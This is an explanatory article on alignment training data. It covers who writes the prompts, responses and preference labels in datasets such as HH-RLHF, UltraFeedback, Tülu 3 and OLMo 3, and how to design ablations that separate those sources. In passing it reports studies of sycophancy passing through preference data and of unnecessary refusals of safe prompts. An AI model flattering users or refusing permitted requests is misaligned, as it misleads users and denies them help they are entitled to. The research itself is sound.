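# Human-written and model-labeled sources in alignment data: how to tell which behaviors come from the annotator and which from the prompts

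## What an alignment data mixture contains and who supplied each part

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It can then continue almost any passage, but it is not yet an assistant. Developers turn it into one by training it on the alignment data mixture, a much smaller set of example answers and judgments about which of two answers is better. People supplied most of this data for the early systems. In recent open recipes, other language models write most of the answers and make most of the judgments. A bad habit in the finished assistant may therefore come from the people or models that wrote the answers, from those that judged them, or from the kinds of requests in the data.

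Four habits matter here. A factual error is a false claim presented as true. Hedging is expressing uncertainty or qualifying an answer. A refusal is a response that declines all or part of the user's request. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candor.

### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

A demonstration is a prompt with one response for the model to imitate. The prompt might be "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" and the response "Yes, it is meat in a split roll." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the response token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the loss is

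$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Training lowers this number by making the written response more probable. Everything in the response counts: the facts, but also the tone, the length and the willingness to answer at all. This matters for comparisons between human and model authors, because they differ in several ways at once. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), model-written responses had an average length of 243.2 against 78.5 for human ones, and they were less diverse.

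### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one response to a question about hot dogs is a flat yes and the other says it depends on individual beliefs. If the annotator picks the flat yes, training on the pair slightly discourages hedging. If neither response had hedged, no annotator, human or machine, could have expressed a preference about hedging through that pair.

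Developers can use such pairs in two ways. The older one goes through a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give the usual loss for training it:

$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $R$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The assistant then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, PPO) trains the assistant to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

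Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the assistant, usually from the end of SFT, and $\beta$ scales the effect of departures from it. When training starts, the assistant and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training multiplies the probability of the chosen response by $e^2$ and that of the rejected one by $e^{-3}$. The quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss drops to about 0.47.

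The loss would be the same if the chosen response had become less likely by a factor of $e$ and the rejected one less likely by a factor of $e^6$, because it depends only on how much one response's likelihood changes relative to the other's. A model trained with DPO therefore learns the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which depends on who wrote each response and who picked the winner.

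### Three slots, each with its own supplier

Movva and colleagues write the process that produces a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

A preference example consists of a prompt $p$, two responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a label $y$ that marks the better response. A person or a model can supply each of these three parts, regardless of who supplied the others, which gives eight kinds of preference data, and more if sources are mixed within a part. A demonstration has only a prompt and a single response.

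Datasets described as "human data" can differ in which parts people supplied. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts, saw two replies to each and picked one to continue the conversation with. Language models, nearly all of them with 52 billion parameters, wrote every response, so SFT on the chosen responses trains a model to imitate another model.

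One slot can also contain material from another. A conversation in HH-RLHF typically has about four comparisons, and the reply the worker picks becomes part of the next prompt, so after the opening turn the "human" prompt contains model text that the worker chose in an earlier comparison. In one large portion of the data, a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained on earlier comparisons screened the candidate replies, usually 16 at a time, before workers saw them.

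The human labels also reflect a particular group of workers rather than people in general. At one stage, roughly 20 workers produced about 80 percent of the data, and crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63 percent of the time. In the harmlessness portion, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, but *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes them as picking the more harmless one. Anyone who uses this data should check which of the two the label marks before training on it.

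The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses human-written responses taken from Reddit comments. Its labels come from Reddit votes, and a comment counts as preferred only if it received more votes than the comment it is compared with and had not been visible for longer.

Published comparisons often blur who supplied each part. Ivison and colleagues sort 14 preference datasets into human, web and synthetic according to the source of the labels. They put HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena under human and UltraFeedback under synthetic, although models wrote the responses in all three. After DPO training, a 13-billion-parameter model averaged 61.0 with their best version of UltraFeedback and 58.1 with HH-RLHF. That gap can't be credited to the label source, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the responses and in size. Movva and colleagues, whose method describes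 seven preference datasets by the features that distinguish their responses, count the Tülu 3 mixture among collections of human feedback, though none of its labels come from humans.

### Six datasets by slot

| Dataset | Size | Prompts from | Responses from | Label from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (databricks-dolly-15k) | 15,015 demonstrations | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | none |
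| HH-RLHF | about 162,000 comparisons | crowdworkers | Anthropic models, mostly 52B | the same crowdworkers |
| Chatbot Arena | 20,465 and 34,269 pairs in the 2023 and 2024 sets | visitors to the site | many different models | the same visitors |
| UltraFeedback | about 61,000 pairs | older datasets, partly human and partly model-written | a pool of models | GPT-4 scores |
| Tülu 3 preference mixture (8B version) | 271,409 pairs | public datasets, real users, GPT-4o | a large pool of models, including Tülu 3's own SFT model | GPT-4o scores; a construction rule for about 20,000 pairs |
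| OLMo 3 preference data (Instruct version) | about 260,000 pairs | mostly reused public and synthetic prompts | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B for about half; a pool of 23 models for most of the rest | which model wrote the response (about half); GPT-4.1 (about half) |

Much of the later work used the UltraFeedback pipeline as a template. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used in the Allen Institute for AI's open recipe of the same name. Four models drawn at random from a pool of 22 answer each prompt. GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating becomes the chosen response, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers becomes the rejected response. For some prompts, one of the answers comes from the model that will be trained on the pairs.

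Labels of this kind are noisy. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the pairs of several open datasets with an independent reward model. In UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 mixture and two others, the model ranked the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. This disagreement does not show whether the original label or the reward model was wrong.

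Prompts are the hardest part to attribute accurately. UltraFeedback compiled its prompts from several earlier datasets, including TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark whose questions Lambert and colleagues removed. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 both took prompts from UltraFeedback. OLMo 3 paired them with new responses and labels, so "UltraFeedback" in its list of sources refers only to the prompts.

### Pairs that need no judge

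In some datasets, nobody compares the two responses because the way the pair is built determines which one is preferred. Tülu 3 has a small set of this kind for precise instruction following. Each example starts with a prompt that has a checkable constraint, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and a response that meets it. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt so that it no longer fully imposes the constraint, and an answer to the rewritten prompt becomes the rejected response to the original.

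OLMo 3, a later open model family from the same institute, does this on a much larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows a heuristic called delta learning, which holds that a pair's value depends mostly on the gap in quality between its responses and much less on how good either one is. A large model, Qwen3 32B, writes every chosen response, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes every rejected one. The team chose this approach because further SFT on the large model's reasoning traces made the reasoning version of OLMo 3 worse, but the same traces became useful again when each was paired with a clearly worse response.

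In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that the Instruct version's data contains 125,000 pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The final turns of those conversations also pair a stronger model with a weaker one, so for slightly more than half of the dataset, the label only shows which model wrote each response.

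The judged half of the data also needed more contrast between responses. When the OLMo team modernized the Tülu-style pipeline with a better judge and better response models, the average benchmark score was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the previous generation's data. The team guessed that all the responses had become too good to contrast. After they always included weak models among the candidates and used the worst response as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. Delta learning alone reached 57.6, and the two kinds of pairs together reached 60.4.

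Author-determined labels make the sources harder to separate. Once we know which model wrote each response, the label term of the factorization carries no further information about the text, so there is no judge to replace. An experimenter can reverse the labels or use a different pair of models, but changing the pair also changes the responses. Every consistent difference between the two models also becomes part of the training signal, intended or not. Length is the clearest example. In a fifth of OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs, the chosen response was longer by 564 tokens or more, which led the team to cap the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn portions. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy is another such difference. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines the biases that a single pair of generating models brings into DPO, and also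 tries several pairs at once.

### From human writers to model writers

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system, which combined SFT on human-written demonstrations with reinforcement learning from human comparisons. Anthropic's work of the same year dropped the demonstration stage. In that work, crowdworkers preferred the trained model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57 percent of the time, an early hint that models could write better responses than people. The Anthropic team warned against reading much into this, since the test was not adversarial and may not represent real tasks.

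Model-written demonstrations spread quickly in 2023. Databricks' *Hello Dolly* (2023) describes the surprise that Alpaca, a Stanford model, behaved much like ChatGPT after tuning on only 50,000 questions and answers. *Under the Surface* (2024) lists Alpaca's data with three other synthetic instruction sets of the period and cites error rates close to 50 percent for two such sets. Weeks after its first Dolly model, Databricks released a second one trained on human-written data. Willison, in *Free Dolly*, thought it much more interesting because about 5,000 employees had written its 15,000 training pairs, while other recent models relied on data derived from GPT-3. Writing training data by hand did not become the norm, and UltraFeedback, also from 2023, used GPT-4 to supply the labels.

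By late 2024 the mixing was routine. For SFT, Lambert and colleagues generally kept an existing response if a person or a frontier model had written it, and otherwise generated a new one with GPT-4o. Two of their sources with responses by people, No Robots and OpenAssistant, account for 16,632 of the mixture's 939,344 prompts, less than 2 percent. (Other parts, such as a compilation of older language-processing tasks, contain human text as well, so the true share is higher.)

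*Olmo 3* goes further. For the Instruct version, the team replaced responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones by GPT-4.1. For the reasoning version, they took prompts from OpenAssistant, a dataset created by volunteers, and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, write the answers. The preference data for that version consists of 200,000 prompts, each with one response by the large Qwen model and one by the small, and contains no judgments. Research in 2026, including Blank and colleagues', still builds on this recipe. Prompts are the only part that people still supply in quantity. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, provides 302,406 of the 2.15 million SFT prompts in the Instruct version, or about 14 percent.

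## How to design an ablation that separates source from prompts

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure what changes. For alignment data, this means training at least two models on data that differ in only one component, such as who wrote the responses, and comparing how the trained models behave. Comparisons between whole datasets don't meet that standard. For example, the 14 preference datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared differed in prompts, responses and labels all at once, and ranged from 6,949 to 500,000 examples. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a gain credited to better annotations may come from more varied prompts or better responses.

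### The procedure

An arm is one version of the data together with the models trained on it. The steps below apply to any of the three slots.

1. State the behavior and its measure before training anything. "Refusal rate" can mean the share of harmful requests that a model declines or the share of harmless ones, and a change in the data can move the two differently. The measure also has noise of its own. In *The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 paper on refusals, the verdict on 5 to 12 percent of prompts flipped between repeated runs of the same model, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next token. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 flips came from the judge that classified the responses.

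2. Choose one slot to change: prompts, responses or labels.

3. Hold the other slots fixed. To change the response source, keep every prompt and get a new response to it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, did this when they kept the questions in two instruction datasets and had a small Llama model write new answers. To change the label source, keep both responses and judge them again. Changing the prompts is less tidy, because a new prompt needs a new response. Here "fixed" can only mean the same writers and judges working under the same instructions. If some prompts drop out of one arm (the model gave no usable answer, or the judge called a tie), drop them from every arm, or the prompt distribution will change too.

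4. Match the number of examples and training steps. Fraser and colleagues cut the larger of their datasets to 14,624 pairs so that it equaled the smaller one.

5. Train each arm several times with different random seeds. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it sets such things as the order of the examples.

6. Test every model on held-out prompts from both distributions. A model trained on medical questions may hedge on medical questions and nowhere else, and a test set drawn only from everyday chat would miss it.

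### A two-by-two example with invented numbers

Suppose a team wants to know whether training on model-written demonstrations makes an assistant refuse more often than training on human-written ones. The team has two prompt distributions, A and B, and trains one model on each of the four combinations of response source and prompt distribution. All four models then answer the same 500 harmless test prompts, half from each distribution. The refusal rates in this example are invented.

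| Response source | Trained on prompts A | Trained on prompts B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6% | 20% |
| Model | 14% | 40% |

Replacing the human-written responses with model-written ones raises refusals by 8 points with prompts A and by 20 with prompts B, so the average source effect is (8 + 20) / 2 = 14 points. Moving from prompts A to prompts B adds 14 points when people write the responses and 26 when a model does, so the average prompt effect is 20 points. The interaction is 12 points, whether calculated from the source effects (20 − 8) or the prompt effects (26 − 14).

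Suppose the team had trained only two models, one on human responses to prompts A and one on model responses to prompts B. The gap would be 40 − 6 = 34 points, which is the sum of the average source effect (14) and the average prompt effect (20). With only these two models, the team couldn't separate the two effects and might attribute the whole gap to the model-written responses. The other unmatched pair is even more misleading because it reverses the direction of the source effect. Human responses to prompts B give 20 percent refusals and model responses to prompts A give 14, even though model-written data causes more refusals with either set of prompts.

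The four cells also fit a regression exactly. Let $s$ be 1 for the model source and 0 for the human one, and let $p$ be 1 for prompts B and 0 for prompts A:

$$\text{refusal rate} = 6 + 8s + 14p + 12sp$$

The coefficient on $s$ is 8, not 14, because it gives the source effect for prompts A alone. Rocke (2025), in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, recommends this 0/1 coding for such conditional predictions. Engineering lecture notes from Purdue University define the interaction as half the difference, which would make it 6 points here, and a regression with the factors coded −1 and +1 would give a coefficient of 3. Comparing interactions from two papers therefore requires checking which convention each one follows.

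The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The odds of refusal are the refusal rate divided by the non-refusal rate. Model responses multiply those odds by 2.55 with prompts A and by 2.67 with prompts B, so there is almost no interaction on the odds scale. The 12 points still matter to users, who will run into the extra refusals, but the 12 points are only weak evidence that model writers handle the B prompts differently.

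### Sampling error and variation between training runs

The 8-point difference with prompts A comes from 500 test prompts, and another 500 would give a slightly different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For two refusal rates, treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{500} + \frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{500}} \approx 0.019$$

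or about 1.9 points. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 4.3 to 11.7 points, well clear of zero.

Because both models answer the same prompts, a paired analysis can reduce the standard error by computing it from the difference on each prompt. If the two models' refusals have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that most of the noise left after pairing usually comes from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces it. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior under study and can increase the variance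 between questions.

In an unpaired comparison, the interaction has a standard error of about 3.4 points, against 1.7 for the average source effect. The team would need four times as many prompts to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect.

The analysis also needs a correction when several test prompts paraphrase the same request, because ten paraphrases of one request carry much less information than ten separate requests. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

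None of these corrections accounts for variation between training runs. The 1.9 points describe only how the gap between two particular models would vary with the choice of test prompts, whereas a claim about data sources concerns the whole range of models that the same data could have produced. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, changing only the seed, with the same model, data and settings, moved compliance with 440 unsafe requests from 73 to 82 percent. That 9-point gap is larger than the 8-point effect in the example.

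In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and built five more training corpora to fix it. They checked how much scores varied between seeds only after that, by retraining one configuration three times with nothing else changed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, while the largest effect they had been interpreting was 6.3 points. The usual error bar for their 1,000 test questions, ±3.4 points, doesn't account for variation between seeds.

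If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and each arm has $k$ runs, the two kinds of error combine roughly as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 3 points in the refusal example, one run per arm gives a total standard error of 4.6 points, and an 8-point difference is no longer convincing. Five runs per arm reduce the error to 2.7 points, which makes the difference convincing again. With only one run per arm, more test prompts would not help much, because they shrink only the first term.

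Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of seeds per arm needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ at the 5 percent level with 90 percent power:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With their standard deviation of 4.4, detecting an 8-point effect would take about 7 seeds, a 6.3-point effect about 11, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. Their budget did not allow enough runs even for their largest effect.

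You can't infer $\sigma$ for one behavior from its value for another. The three Greek runs differed widely in accuracy but reasoned in Greek equally reliably. *Safety for Whom?*, a 2026 study of refusal training, compared two seeds of the same recipes. Refusal of political prompts differed by at most 4.1 points, but unnecessary refusals on XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, differed by up to 8.0. When repeated training costs too much, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. This is much better than having no estimate, but it would miss a failure where one run in three ends up 8 points lower.

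A finding of "no significant difference" between human and model responses may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none, and checks its method on a comparison known to have no true effect. A swap experiment can include the same check by comparing two arms with identical data and different seeds.

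### Why removing a source is not the reverse of adding it

Many ablations remove or add a source instead of swapping it. Removing and adding the same source can give different measurements that are both correct. One team may remove a source from a finished mixture, see little change and conclude that the source does nothing, while another adds it to a small mixture and sees a large change.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a core mixture gives a refusal rate of 5 percent. Adding source S raises it to 20 percent, adding source R instead also raises it to 20, and adding both raises it to 22. The measured effect of S is 15 points when it is added to the core, but 2 points when it is removed from the full mixture. The difference is the interaction between S and R. When two sources teach the same habit, removing only one understates its effect, which is a real risk when related models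 wrote much of the data.

Some published ablations remove a source and others add one. *MixtureVitae* (2025) trained one model on its full pretraining dataset, one without the web text and one without the instruction data. Accuracy on GSM8K, which tests grade-school math, was 0.47 with the full mixture, 0.41 without the web text and 0.03 without the instruction data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes addition tests for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and alignment. Each test run draws half its data from an established mixture and half from the new source. This keeps the total amount of data constant, but the new source replaces half of the established mixture, so the score reflects the loss of that data as well as the gain from the new source.

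In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured the effect of such displacement. They generated eight types of training task from one set of neuroscience papers, gave every run exactly 6,000 examples split equally among its task types, and tested on a type that the run had not seen. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 20 percent of multi-hop questions (which require several linked facts) before any tuning, and only 22 percent after training on all seven other types. When they dropped three types, including one that asked for critiques of methods, accuracy rose to 34 percent. One harmful source had canceled most of the benefit of the others, so anyone who tested the helpful sources alongside the critiques would have thought them nearly useless.

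Their additive model, with one number per source, explained about three quarters of the variation between unseen mixtures on this corpus. Adding a term for every pair of sources raised that to about 84 percent. A simple sum is therefore a fair first approximation there, although the sources also interact. On a second, smaller corpus, the pair terms made predictions slightly worse.

With a fixed budget, changing the number of sources also changes how many examples each one contributes. With 6,000 examples, a mixture of three sources has 2,000 from each, and a mixture of six has 1,000. Siboni and Rostami acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of a source from the effect of how many examples it contributes. They also found that reordering the same examples could change accuracy when a harmful source was among them, so the order should be the same across arms, or random in all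 of them.

A swap avoids some of this trouble because it keeps the number of examples and the rest of the mixture the same, but it only compares the new source with the one being replaced.

### How much of a source it takes

A swap can be partial. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. They used three such pairs of groups, divided by party, education and religion. For each pair, they built eleven training sets, raising the share of examples with the first group's answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 and using the other group's answers for the rest. The questions came from the same pool throughout, so the training sets differed in whose answers the model learned.

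The researchers trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to a question and training favors those that earn more reward than the rest. Half of the evaluation used "covered" questions, whose paraphrases had appeared in training, and half used "uncovered" questions, whose paraphrases had not. Among a model's answers that matched either group, the score was the share that matched the first.

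On covered questions, the models became more one-sided than their data. When 70 percent of the examples had Democrats' answers, for instance, the trained models generally gave Democrats' answers more than 70 percent of the time. Averaged over the eight unevenly balanced mixtures between 10 and 90 percent, SFT overshot by 13 to 17 points out of a possible 25, depending on the model and the pair of groups. Training with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO overshot least, by 0.2 to 8.4 points. Of the 45 combinations of model, training path and pair of groups, only one was less one-sided than its data.

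On uncovered questions, preferences still followed the training data when the mixture was between about 30 and 70 percent, but leveled off outside that range. In all but two of the 45 combinations, the average preference was weaker than the imbalance in the data.

Part of the overshoot comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most probable answer. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4 counts as siding fully with the first. When Liu and colleagues scored the full probabilities, the overshoot shrank, most of all after SFT, but did not disappear. On average, it disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Reversing the order of the answer options also reversed the trend in most cases, so the models had partly learned to favor certain option numbers rather than certain opinions. Refusals and hedges in free text may well follow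 a different curve.

Even so, the experiment gives a strong reason not to infer a source's effect from its share of the data. If replacing all human responses with model responses adds 14 points to the refusal rate, replacing 10 percent of them may not add 1.4. A team that raised a source's share from 70 to 100 percent could see almost no change on new questions and wrongly conclude that the source was harmless, when most of its effect had already appeared as its share rose from 30 to 70 percent.

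A source's share of one kind of prompt can also matter more than its share of the whole mixture. Liu and colleagues diluted the opinion examples with up to five times as many general exam questions. The overshoot shrank slightly when the two were equal in number, and further dilution brought no consistent reduction. The balance of opinions within the opinion examples mattered far more than how much of the mixture those examples made up. A source that supplies 2 percent of an alignment data mixture could therefore still decide how the model handles medical questions, if most of the medical examples come from it. An ablation should test several shares, including the one planned for training, and count each share within the relevant kind of prompt.

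### What else changes when the source changes

Even with matched prompts and enough seeds, "human" and "model" arms differ in more than who did the work.

Length is the easiest difference to see. If the gap is as wide as in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, equal numbers of demonstrations give the model arm about three times as much response text to learn from. The arms then can't match on both examples and tokens, so a careful team would run the comparison once with each matched. Length can also distort the measurement, since a longer answer has more room for a false claim or a "perhaps". When Siboni and Rostami rescored only the single-sentence answers in their tests, the two largest effects survived, but two others vanished or reversed. On the training side, Liu and colleagues compared the reasoning texts written for their two groups' answers on average length and on the number of hedging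 expressions, from a fixed list that included "somewhat" and "I suppose", and found no systematic difference. Any swap aimed at hedging should include a check like this one.

Quality is harder to equalize, because a strong model may write better answers than a hurried contractor, and a weak model worse ones. In experiments by He and colleagues, preference pairs worked best when both responses scored high, the gap between them was moderate, and the data mixed responses from the model being trained with responses from other models. The source of the responses therefore mattered as well as their quality. A second model arm with a weaker writer is a useful control. If the two model arms differ from each other as much as either differs from the human arm, the result reflects the writers' ability rather than whether they were human. Equalizing length can upset the match in quality, because trimming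 responses changes their quality and asking the model to be brief changes its instructions.

Annotator guidelines can matter more than the choice of annotator. He et al. had one judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, label responses to the same prompts under six sets of instructions, and trained on equal numbers of pairs each time. The average benchmark score was 43.45 when the judge scored each response separately, and 40.33 when it compared two responses with detailed guidelines and explanations. In a separate test, replacing that judge with a specialized reward model lowered the score by only 1.4 points. The scores have no error bars, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But human annotators and the model judge should get the same guidelines, because if the humans work from a long handbook and the model from a three-line prompt, swapping the label source also swaps the guidelines.

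Developers trained most teacher models on people's preferences, so the model source usually carries human judgments too. Those preferences can pass to models trained on the teacher's answers. Liu and colleagues took pairs of models trained toward opposite groups, had them answer commonsense, exam and math questions, and trained smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion, yet in every comparison the students of the two teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers. So when human and model labels produce similar assistants, one explanation is that the teacher learned from people much like the annotators. Using several teachers from different developers helps, though their training data may overlap.

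The starting model also brings in earlier sources. He et al. began from the Tülu 3 SFT model and Ivison et al. from its predecessor, so both groups measured changes to a model already trained on a mixture of human and model responses. How much this matters depends on the training method. In the opinion experiments, a second round of SFT on roughly balanced data could erase an existing preference, but DPO on balanced data left models close to their original preference. With DPO, a model with a strong lean became neutral only when a clear majority of the new examples favored the other side.

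The experiment by Fraser and colleagues shows how the starting model can affect the interpretation of a swap. They replaced the original answers with answers from the same model they then trained, and compliance with unsafe requests rose much less than it did with the original answers. But training a model on its own answers barely changes it, so the result may reflect how far the data lay from the starting model more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. A pretrained base model with one shared SFT stage is a cleaner starting point. If that isn't possible, researchers should at least run the same tests on the starting model as on the arms, so they can compare refusal rates.

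## Replacing human-written responses with model-written ones on the same prompts

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt of Utrecht University followed much of this procedure for demonstrations. They kept Dolly's prompts and had twelve language models write new answers. There were four small models (about 8 to 10 billion parameters), four medium (70 to 123 billion) and four large (400 billion or more, where the size is public). For each size class, they built one dataset from the answers of a single Llama 3.1 model and another from a mixture of all four models' answers. Dolly's original human answers were the control.

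Schaffelder and Gatt then used SFT to fine-tune two Llama 3.1 assistants, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, keeping the settings the same throughout. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They trained the 8B model on the human data and the two small-class datasets, and the 70B model on all seven datasets. They held out about 1,500 Dolly prompts for testing.

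### How the two sets of answers differ

The model-written answers are three times as long as the human ones on average, but most human answers are shorter than the human average. Half have 44 tokens or fewer, while the model averages range from 165 tokens for Falcon 3 to 308 for DeepSeek-V3.

People also used more varied language. On a scale where 100 means no repeated phrases, human answers scored 89 and the twelve models scored between 76 and 86. These scores measure repetition within single responses, which favors short answers. Vocabulary growth is a better comparison because it accounts for the amount of text. The researchers' fitted curves predict about 64,000 distinct words in a million tokens of human answers, compared with about 43,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. People and models differed much less in variety of meaning (0.971 and 0.951 on a scale from 0 to 1), probably because most answers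 to the same factual question have much the same content.

Newer models have not closed this gap. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares math problems and essay feedback written by people and by models. Even after attempts to increase variety, output from frontier models was 66.2 percent more homogeneous than human text by a measure of phrase overlap. When the researchers applied DPO to the feedback, the training loss collapsed almost immediately because style alone distinguished the human text from the model text.

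The difference that matters most for training is predictability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the response. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of the other small models and 7.04 on the human ones. The 70B model showed the same order, with 1.21, 2.11 and 5.44. (Medians are necessary here because a few bizarre responses push the 8B model's average on human text above 500,000.)

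Part of this gap comes from how the models generated their answers. Schaffelder and Gatt used a temperature of 0.7 and let the models choose only among the most probable tokens, which removes most of the surprising words from the models' answers but not from the human-written ones.

### What changed in the tuned models

The results for the 8B model show the main pattern. The table reports how predictable each tuned model's output is under the untuned model.

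| Source of training responses | Perplexity of its output | Its perplexity on human answers | Lexical diversity within a response | Lexical diversity across responses | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 0.258 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 | 0.193 |
| Four small models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 | 0.159 |
| People | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 | −0.013 |

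Training on human answers roughly doubled output perplexity, while training on model answers barely changed it. The 70B model's output perplexity similarly rose from 1.20 to 2.41 with human answers and stayed between 1.15 and 1.42 with all six model-written datasets.

The models tuned on human-written responses also became the best at predicting human text, but the test text came from Dolly, so they may have learned how Databricks employees answer questions rather than how people write in general. Training on one model's answers made the 8B model worse at predicting human text, while training on a mixture of four models' answers made it better, so the mixture was a closer substitute for the human data.

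The results on diversity are less clear. Human data raised diversity within responses for both models. Across responses, it gave the 8B model the lowest score of the four and raised the 70B model's score from 58.4 to 61.5. The across-response scores come from samples of only 100, and diversity of meaning did not differ significantly between conditions. A developer can't count on human demonstrations alone to make an assistant's answers more varied.

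The last column shows the models' self-preference as judges. All the models in a size class summarized 100 news articles, and the tuned Llama models then compared the summaries in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Self-preference is the judge's average preference for the Llama summaries minus its average preference for the others, so zero means no bias. Human data brought the 8B judge's self-preference to zero, but that judge chose every source's summaries, including the human ones, almost exactly half the time. A judge that had lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad would get the same score.

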